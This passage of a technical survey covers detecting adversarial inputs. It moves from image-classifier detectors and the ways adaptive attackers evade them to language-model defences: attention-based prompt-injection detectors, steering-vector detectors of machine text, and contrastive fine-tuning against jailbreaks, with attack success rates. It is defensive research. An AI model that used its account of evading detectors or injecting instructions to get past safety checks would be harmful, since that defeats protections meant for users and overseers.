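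The Mahalanobis score relies mostly on the minor directions, which the classifier hardly uses. In telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, it had an AUC of 93.92 with all the directions, 94.05 with only the 503 minor ones and 88.09 with only the nine major ones.

Kamoi and Kobayashi then ignored class labels and measured each image's distance from a single overall mean. The AUC stayed at 93.92. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, it fell from 95.9 to 95.8. The class means helped in some cases, notably against DeepFool on CIFAR-100, where the AUC fell from 85.3 to 73.5 without them.

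This is evidence against the idea that gaps between classes make the detector work. With a single mean, the distance between classes counts as variance, and Σ⁻¹ divides it out, so moving the classes further apart would make the score less sensitive along those directions. The detector also seems to have a weakness. If the classifier barely uses the directions that reveal an attack, an attacker can probably correct the features along them without undoing the misclassification.

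The detector is still in use as a baseline. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares its own method with it.

### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows the detector can aim for features that are typical of another class. If a perturbed image has the same features as a real photograph of a truck, a detector that uses only those features can't flag one without flagging the other. Wider gaps between classes don't help here unless K stays small, because the attacker moves the image's features all the way across the gap instead of leaving them inside it.

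In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors, including the kernel density score. Most defences that caught weak attacks such as FGSM failed against stronger ones.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports results for two later defences that could reject inputs. One flagged images whose class scores changed too much under added noise, and the other rejected images whose class scores from a generative model were unusual. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacks that took the whole defence into account reduced accuracy to 0% for the first and 1% for the second.

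The results for the Mahalanobis detector are similar but less dramatic. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) reports a test on 1,700 perturbed images that had fooled a ResNet110 but not a detector. An attack on both the network and the detector let 25.7% of the images evade the Mahalanobis detector, compared with 16.5% for the paper's own detector. Both figures are lower limits, since a better attack could succeed more often.

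Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested the Mahalanobis detector on the reverse kind of attack, which changes an image so much that people struggle to recognise it while the network still labels it correctly. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, the detector caught all of the attacked images, while detectors based on confidence caught none. An attacker who took the Mahalanobis detector into account evaded it without making the attack less successful. The attacks were allowed much larger changes than usual, up to about 16 in L2 norm on CIFAR-10, which makes evasion easier.

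There is also a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims about detection. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any detector that is robust at a budget of ε yields a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search for any accepted input within ε/2 and return that one's label.

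Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image x by at most ε/2, and the detector rejects the result. The classifier then searches within ε/2 of the rejected image for an input that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds lies within ε of x, and a detector that is robust at ε never accepts such an input with the wrong label. The search is far too slow to run on a real network, but the classifier needs no extra training data.

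Conversely, a classifier that is robust to perturbations of a given size can be turned into a detector that is robust to perturbations twice as large, though the detector may reject more clean images. This matches the earlier example with d = 10 and K = 20, where the option to reject doubled the guaranteed input change. Certified results also fit closely, with one classifier reaching 39% certified accuracy at 4/255 and one detector reaching 37% at 8/255.

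Tramèr used the theorem to check whether the results of 14 published detectors were plausible. Lee and colleagues' results for the Mahalanobis detector imply at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20/255, counting rejected attacks as successes for the detector. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 81% accuracy at 10/255, while the best one known at the time had 59%. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was better than any known at the time, so the reported results were probably overstated. The argument isn't conclusive, because a classifier with unlimited computing power might be more robust than a practical one. Tramèr thinks this unlikely, since robust classifiers seem to be limited by data.

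Passing the check proves little. The detector based on added noise was one of the two that passed, with a claimed accuracy of 66% at 8/255 compared with 79% for the best classifier at 4/255, but its accuracy later fell to 0%.

### FeatureLens and linear separability

More recently, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim in *FeatureLens* that a simple linear boundary can separate perturbed images from clean ones. They compute 51 numbers directly from the image. Nine describe its frequency content, 39 its brightness gradients, two its edges and textures, and one its distance from a reference set of clean images. A small conventional classifier then labels the image as clean or perturbed. The method does not use the network under attack, so it doesn't depend on how far apart that network places its classes.

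Yang and colleagues support the method with two theorems. In both, φ stands for the 51 numbers, x for a clean image and x′ for its perturbed copy. The first theorem gives a lower bound on the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′) in terms of the changes in high-frequency energy and gradient entropy. It follows directly from the fact that a vector is at least as long as the vector formed by any two of its components. If the attack changes neither quantity, the bound is zero.

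The second theorem requires the distance to exceed the variation among images of the same class, and concludes that a linear classifier can separate x from x′. The proof uses

w = φ(x′) − φ(x) and b = −wᵀφ(x) − ½‖w‖².

With these values, wᵀφ + b equals −½‖w‖² for the clean image and +½‖w‖² for the perturbed one. This works for any two different points, so the condition on the distance isn't needed. The separating hyperplane also depends on the pair, so a defender who sees only x′ can't calculate it.

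A useful detector needs a single threshold that works for all images, and the condition does not guarantee one. For example, if a single feature has the values 0 and 1 on two clean images, the variation among them is 1. If the attack moves the first to −2 and the second to 3, each has moved by 2 and satisfies the condition, but no single threshold separates −2 and 3 from 0 and 1.

An attacker also does not have to satisfy the condition, because nothing sets a minimum for the change in the 51 features. The budget only limits how much the image may change. To a first approximation, at least 3,021 of the 3,072 independent directions in a CIFAR-10 image leave all 51 features unchanged. An attacker who knows the features would look for a misclassification along those directions.

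The experiments tested the detector only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade it. Accuracy was at least 97.8% when the same kind of attack was used in training and testing, and ranged from 86.17% to 99.6% when the kinds differed. On images designed to make vision-language models comply with malicious prompts, accuracy was 98.20% with no limit on the perturbation, 94.83% with a limit of 64/255 and 86.82% with a limit of 16/255. Detection therefore got worse as the changes to the image, and presumably to the 51 features, became smaller.

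## Language models: telling benign from malicious inputs by their internal states

A language model assistant reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as emails and web pages. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in that text, and the model may follow it as if the user had given it. The classes to separate are benign and malicious text, and the perturbation is a change in wording.

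Text has no agreed counterpart to the perturbation budget. An attacker can replace every word of a hidden instruction as long as the model still follows it, so it is not obvious what input distance the bound d/(2K) should refer to. None of the methods below is guaranteed to work against every rewording.

Some of these methods read a separation that the model's internal states already contain. Others change the states to create one.

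### Attention heads as measurements

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, applied Fisher's discriminant to a model's attention heads. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, several attention heads each spread a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far, and the weights set how much each token contributes to the head's output. Kawasaki and Lee take the weights at the last token of the input. If a head puts a total weight A(I) on the user's instruction and A(D) on the outside data, its focus score is

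FS = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D)).

A head that puts 0.3 on the instruction, 0.2 on the data and the rest elsewhere has a focus score of 0.6.

Attention Tracker, a 2025 detector by Hung and colleagues, is based on their observation that an injected instruction draws attention away from the user's. It uses labelled examples to select attention heads whose mean focus on the user's instruction falls under attack by more than four times the sum of the standard deviations for benign and attacked inputs. It then averages the selected heads' focus with equal weight and flags text with a low average.

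Kawasaki and Lee's detector, AttnDA, uses every head and gives each its own weight. It needs the same statistics as Attention Tracker, namely each head's mean and variance on benign and on malicious examples. Kawasaki and Lee ignore correlations between heads, which makes both covariance matrices diagonal. Fisher's solution then reduces to one weight per head,

w = (μ_mal − μ_ben) / ( (1 − ε)(σ²_mal + σ²_ben) + ε ).

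The detector's output is the weighted sum of all the focus scores, and a high value marks the text as malicious. The small constant ε keeps heads with a tiny estimated variance from dominating, as λ does in Deep LDA.

Suppose one head's mean focus falls from 0.6 to 0.5 under attack, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each class, and another's falls from 0.6 to 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each class. Without ε, their weights are −20 and −2.5, so the head with the smaller but less variable fall has eight times the weight. With ε = 0.01, the weights are −6.7 and −2.2.

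### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Kawasaki and Lee tested both detectors on five models with between about 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, using four data sets:

- deepset, with 662 short prompts
- AgentDojo, where an agent meets injections in the output of its tools, with 51 examples from its banking and Slack tasks
- InjecAgent, also about agents with tools, with 992 attacks and 16 benign examples
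- LLMail-Inject, with 272 attack emails from a public contest and 272 benign versions, which a language model produced by deleting the injected text

The table gives the AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), averaged over the five models. Each cell lists Attention Tracker first and AttnDA second. The last column averages the results of training on each of the other three data sets.

| Test set | Trained on the same data set | Trained on synthetic examples | Trained on another data set |
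|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| AgentDojo | 0.62 / 0.94 | 0.57 / 0.62 | 0.57 / 0.64 |
| InjecAgent | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.76 / 0.83 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.84 | 0.81 / 0.81 |

Fisher's weights made the largest difference on AgentDojo, but only when the training examples also came from AgentDojo. On that data set, 41.7% of the heads in Qwen2 1.5B focused more on the user's instruction under attack, and Attention Tracker discards all such heads. The weights that AttnDA learned on AgentDojo were nearly unrelated to those from the other data sets, with cosines between 0.06 and 0.17, whereas pairs of weight vectors fitted to different random resamples of AgentDojo had an average cosine of 0.80. Attacks inside long tool outputs therefore seem to affect different heads from attacks in short prompts.

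Across the 12 pairs of different training and test sets, the average AUC was 0.79 for AttnDA and 0.75 for Attention Tracker. A logistic regression on the model's last-layer hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token, averaged 0.58, although it did well on most data sets when trained on them. Kawasaki and Lee suspect that hidden states carry more detail about particular texts, such as their keywords, which makes overfitting easier.

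These results are uncertain because the data sets are small. InjecAgent has only 16 benign examples for both training and testing, so a single benign text can shift the AUC noticeably. For AgentDojo, the 95% interval around AttnDA's 0.94 is 0.84 to 1.00, and this interval does not include the uncertainty from training on so few examples.

Kawasaki and Lee report no miss or false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold, but these can be roughly estimated from the AUC. If the detector's scores are normally distributed within each class, the AUC is Φ(√J), where J is Fisher's ratio. An AUC of 0.94 then corresponds to J = 2.4 and 0.79 to J = 0.65, compared with 4.3 for petal width in Fisher's irises. If both classes also have the same spread, a threshold that flags 1% of benign text would catch about 45% of attacks at an AUC of 0.94 and about 12% at 0.79. A detector for an assistant that reads thousands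 of documents a day would need to be much more accurate.

They also did not test AttnDA against an attacker who knows about it. The LLMail-Inject contestants adapted their attacks to the defences of a simulated email assistant, but those defences did not include AttnDA.

### Why the gap needs dividing by the spread

Kawasaki and Lee also varied the covariance matrix in Fisher's formula, using Qwen2 1.5B and training on AgentDojo. The first column of numbers gives the AUC on AgentDojo, and the second gives the average AUC over the other three data sets.

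| Covariance | AgentDojo | Other data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Full, all heads | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Full within each layer | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Diagonal (AttnDA) | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| None, raw gap between the means | 0.83 | 0.60 |

The last row weights each head by the difference between its class means and ignores the spread. On LLMail-Inject this gave an AUC of 0.31, so the detector usually ranked benign emails as more suspicious than attacks. Dividing each difference by the head's variance raised the AUC to 0.86.

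The full matrix does badly for a different reason. Qwen2 1.5B has 336 heads, so the matrix has 56,616 separate entries, which must be estimated from only 51 AgentDojo examples. Many of the estimated correlations are due to chance or specific to AgentDojo. The comparison covers one small model and one small training set, so the best choice could differ for others.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, give the same warning about raw gaps in a study of how training changes a model's internal states. They looked at two unwanted behaviours, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), in 23 models. The distance between the average states with and without the behaviour is meaningful, they argue, only if it is large compared with the variation within each group. Their score is therefore a version of Fisher's ratio, and they stabilise the within-class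 covariance Σ_w by mixing in a tenth of its average variance:

0.9 Σ_w + 0.1 (tr(Σ_w)/q) I,

where q is the number of dimensions. The added term grows with the features, so the score keeps the scale invariance of Fisher's ratio. AttnDA's constant ε breaks it, which matters little because focus scores always lie between 0 and 1.

The study also suggests that a detector of malicious text could lose accuracy when its model is updated, though the study did not include such a detector. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on example answers, the directions that had separated the two groups in the original model kept between 81% and 97% of the separation that newly fitted directions achieved. After a second round of training on preferences between answers, the figure fell as low as 71%.

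### Creating a separation with a steering vector

Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, try to enlarge the separation before reading it. Their two classes are human-written and machine-generated text, so the aim is to identify the author, not to stop an attack. A frozen language model, Llama 3.1 8B in most experiments, reads the text, and the method adds one learned vector v to the hidden state of every token at layer 11. It then averages the hidden states of the last eight layers over the final quarter of the text and rescales the average to length 1. For a text x of class y, the loss is

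L = −log [ exp(β μ_yᵀf_v(x)) / Σ_c exp(β μ_cᵀf_v(x)) ],

where f_v(x) is the rescaled average, μ_c is a running mean of the features of class c, also of length 1, and β = 2.5. This is the softmax loss of the Max-Mahalanobis networks with centres that move.

Adding the same vector to every text can separate two classes because the remaining layers are nonlinear, so the resulting shift depends on the text. If those layers were linear and nothing rescaled the result, both class means would move by the same amount and the gap between them would stay the same. On 512 held-out pairs, Liang and Li projected the shift onto the difference between the two class centres. The projection averaged −1.67 for human text and +0.39 for machine text.

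The detector flags a text as machine-generated if (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀf_v(x) exceeds a threshold, where μ₁ is the machine centre and μ₀ the human one. This score uses the raw difference between the means, without dividing by spread. It suits classes that scatter equally in all directions around their centres, as Liang and Li assume. They train the vector with the same rule.

The detector was trained on 512 pairs of human and GPT-3.5 texts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught at least 99.9% of texts from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It also caught 91.9% of texts from Google's PaLM and 83.0% from Claude Instant, neither of which was in its training data. RepreGuard, which reads hidden states without changing them, caught 81.4% and 78.5%. On a newer benchmark, the detector caught 60.5% when trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested on GPT-5.4, compared with 17.1% for RepreGuard.

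This advantage is much smaller over simple classifiers that use the same unsteered hidden states. When a model had rewritten every sentence of a human document, Steer-to-Detect caught 81% of texts from unfamiliar generators and logistic regression caught 79%. When it had rewritten half the sentences, they caught 38% and 34%, and a small neural network caught 37%. Most of the separation was therefore already present in the unsteered states. The choice of frozen model mattered far more than steering. The average AUC was 99.6% with Llama 3.1 8B and 68.5% with Mistral 7B, and Liang and Li acknowledge that steering does little when the two kinds of text already overlap strongly.

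They also prove a limit on false alarms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true false-alarm rate differs from the target by at most

√( log(2/δ) / (2n) ) + 1/n,

where n is the number of human texts used to set the threshold. With 1,000 texts and 95% confidence, this comes to 4.4 percentage points, which is loose for a target of 1%. In practice the rates were between 0.8% and 1.3%. The proof also assumes that new human texts resemble those used to set the threshold.

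In one test, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught 96.7% of unaltered machine text but only 23.6%, 67.3% and 84.9% after three kinds of paraphrasing. It still caught more than 90% after small changes to characters and words. None of these alterations targeted the steering vector, so it is still unknown how well the detector would work against someone who knows the vector.

### Fine-tuning to push harmful and benign text apart

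A larger intervention changes the weights of a model. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, fine-tuned a small text encoder that runs separately from the assistant. Their targets include jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model give answers that it should refuse. The loss compares pairs of texts:

L = log( 1 + Σ_p Σ_n e^(λ(s_n − s_p)) ),

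where s_p is the cosine similarity of a pair from the same class, s_n that of a harmful text and a benign one, and λ a scale factor. The loss falls as same-class pairs become more similar than mixed pairs. Qiu and Li then group each class into several clusters and label a new text by comparing its distances to the nearest harmful and the nearest benign cluster centre.

The classes separated well on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and benign prompts. The silhouette score, which compares each example's average distance to its own class with its average distance to the other class, was 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Fine-tuning raised the detector's accuracy from 79.3% to 94.1%, but an ordinary linear classifier on the same features reached 94.4%.

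Average accuracy fell to 71.9% when Qiu and Li trained the detector on one data set and tested it on another, across 12 such pairs. The detector missed 26% of harmful texts and flagged 33% of benign ones. Average accuracy is 68.0% without the two pairs whose training and test data share some prompts. Part of the drop may come from the labels, which apply to a question together with its answer in one data set and to what the user wrote in the others.

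Qiu and Li's detector got worse when they also pushed clusters of harmful texts away from one another. The silhouette score among those clusters rose from 0.22 to 0.89, but the separation between harmful and benign text fell from 0.91 to 0.47, and accuracy fell to 91.2%. Their data include adversarial prompts, but they did not test prompts written to evade the detector.

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, fine-tuned the assistant itself, so that it stops giving useful answers to harmful requests. Let h and b be the hidden states of a harmful and a benign text in the original model, h′ and b′ the same states in the tuned model, and m the mean of h′ over the batch. The two main terms are triplet losses:

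L_harmful = max(0, d(h′, m) − d(h′, h) + margin)

L_benign = max(0, d(b′, b) − d(b′, m) + margin).

The first term gathers harmful states together and moves them away from their original positions. The second keeps benign states close to their original positions and away from the harmful mean. Another term keeps the model's output on benign text close to the original model's. *Circuit breakers*, an earlier method, only moves harmful states away from their original positions and holds benign ones in place.

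Related methods differ mainly in which hidden states they move. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) uses one loss to steer hidden states away from harmful content and another to preserve them on benign content. *SafeInt* (2025) pushes the states of jailbreak prompts towards those of openly unsafe requests and away from those of safe ones.

Simko and colleagues trained on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 benign examples, then attacked Llama 3 8B in two ways. One attack searched for wording that would produce a harmful answer. The other altered the numerical vectors that represent the words, which gives an attacker more freedom. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. StrongREJECT and HarmBench are automated judges of the answers.

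| Defence | Wording attack, StrongREJECT | Vector attack, StrongREJECT | Vector attack, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 3.8 | 29.3 | 90.2 |
| Triplet loss | 0.0 | 12.2 | 65.9 |
| Triplet loss, also trained on attacked states | 2.5 | 4.9 | 75.6 |

The judges' scores differ so widely because HarmBench tends to count an answer as harmful if it starts by complying, even when the rest is nonsense. The vector attacks covered only 41 requests, so the difference between 12.2% and 4.9% is three requests. The tuned models kept their general ability. With the full method, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 74.9%, compared with 75.4% before tuning.

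Separating the two classes may not have produced the gain. Simko and colleagues also trained a model without the term that pushes benign states away from the harmful mean. This model did about as well overall as the full one, slightly worse against wording attacks and better against vector attacks.

They tested unfamiliar formats by translating harmful requests into five languages and changing their capitalisation. For each request, they took the version whose states the fine-tuning had moved least and divided that movement by the movement for the original wording. The average ratio was 0.80 for the triplet loss and 0.63 for circuit breakers, where 1 means that the new format made no difference. The ratio does not measure whether the model refused.

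Both attacks had access to the defended model's weights, so this experiment comes closest of these to testing an informed attacker. But Simko and colleagues used existing attacks, tried each wording attack only once per request, and warn that more attempts could succeed more often. Their defence was weaker on Mistral 7B.
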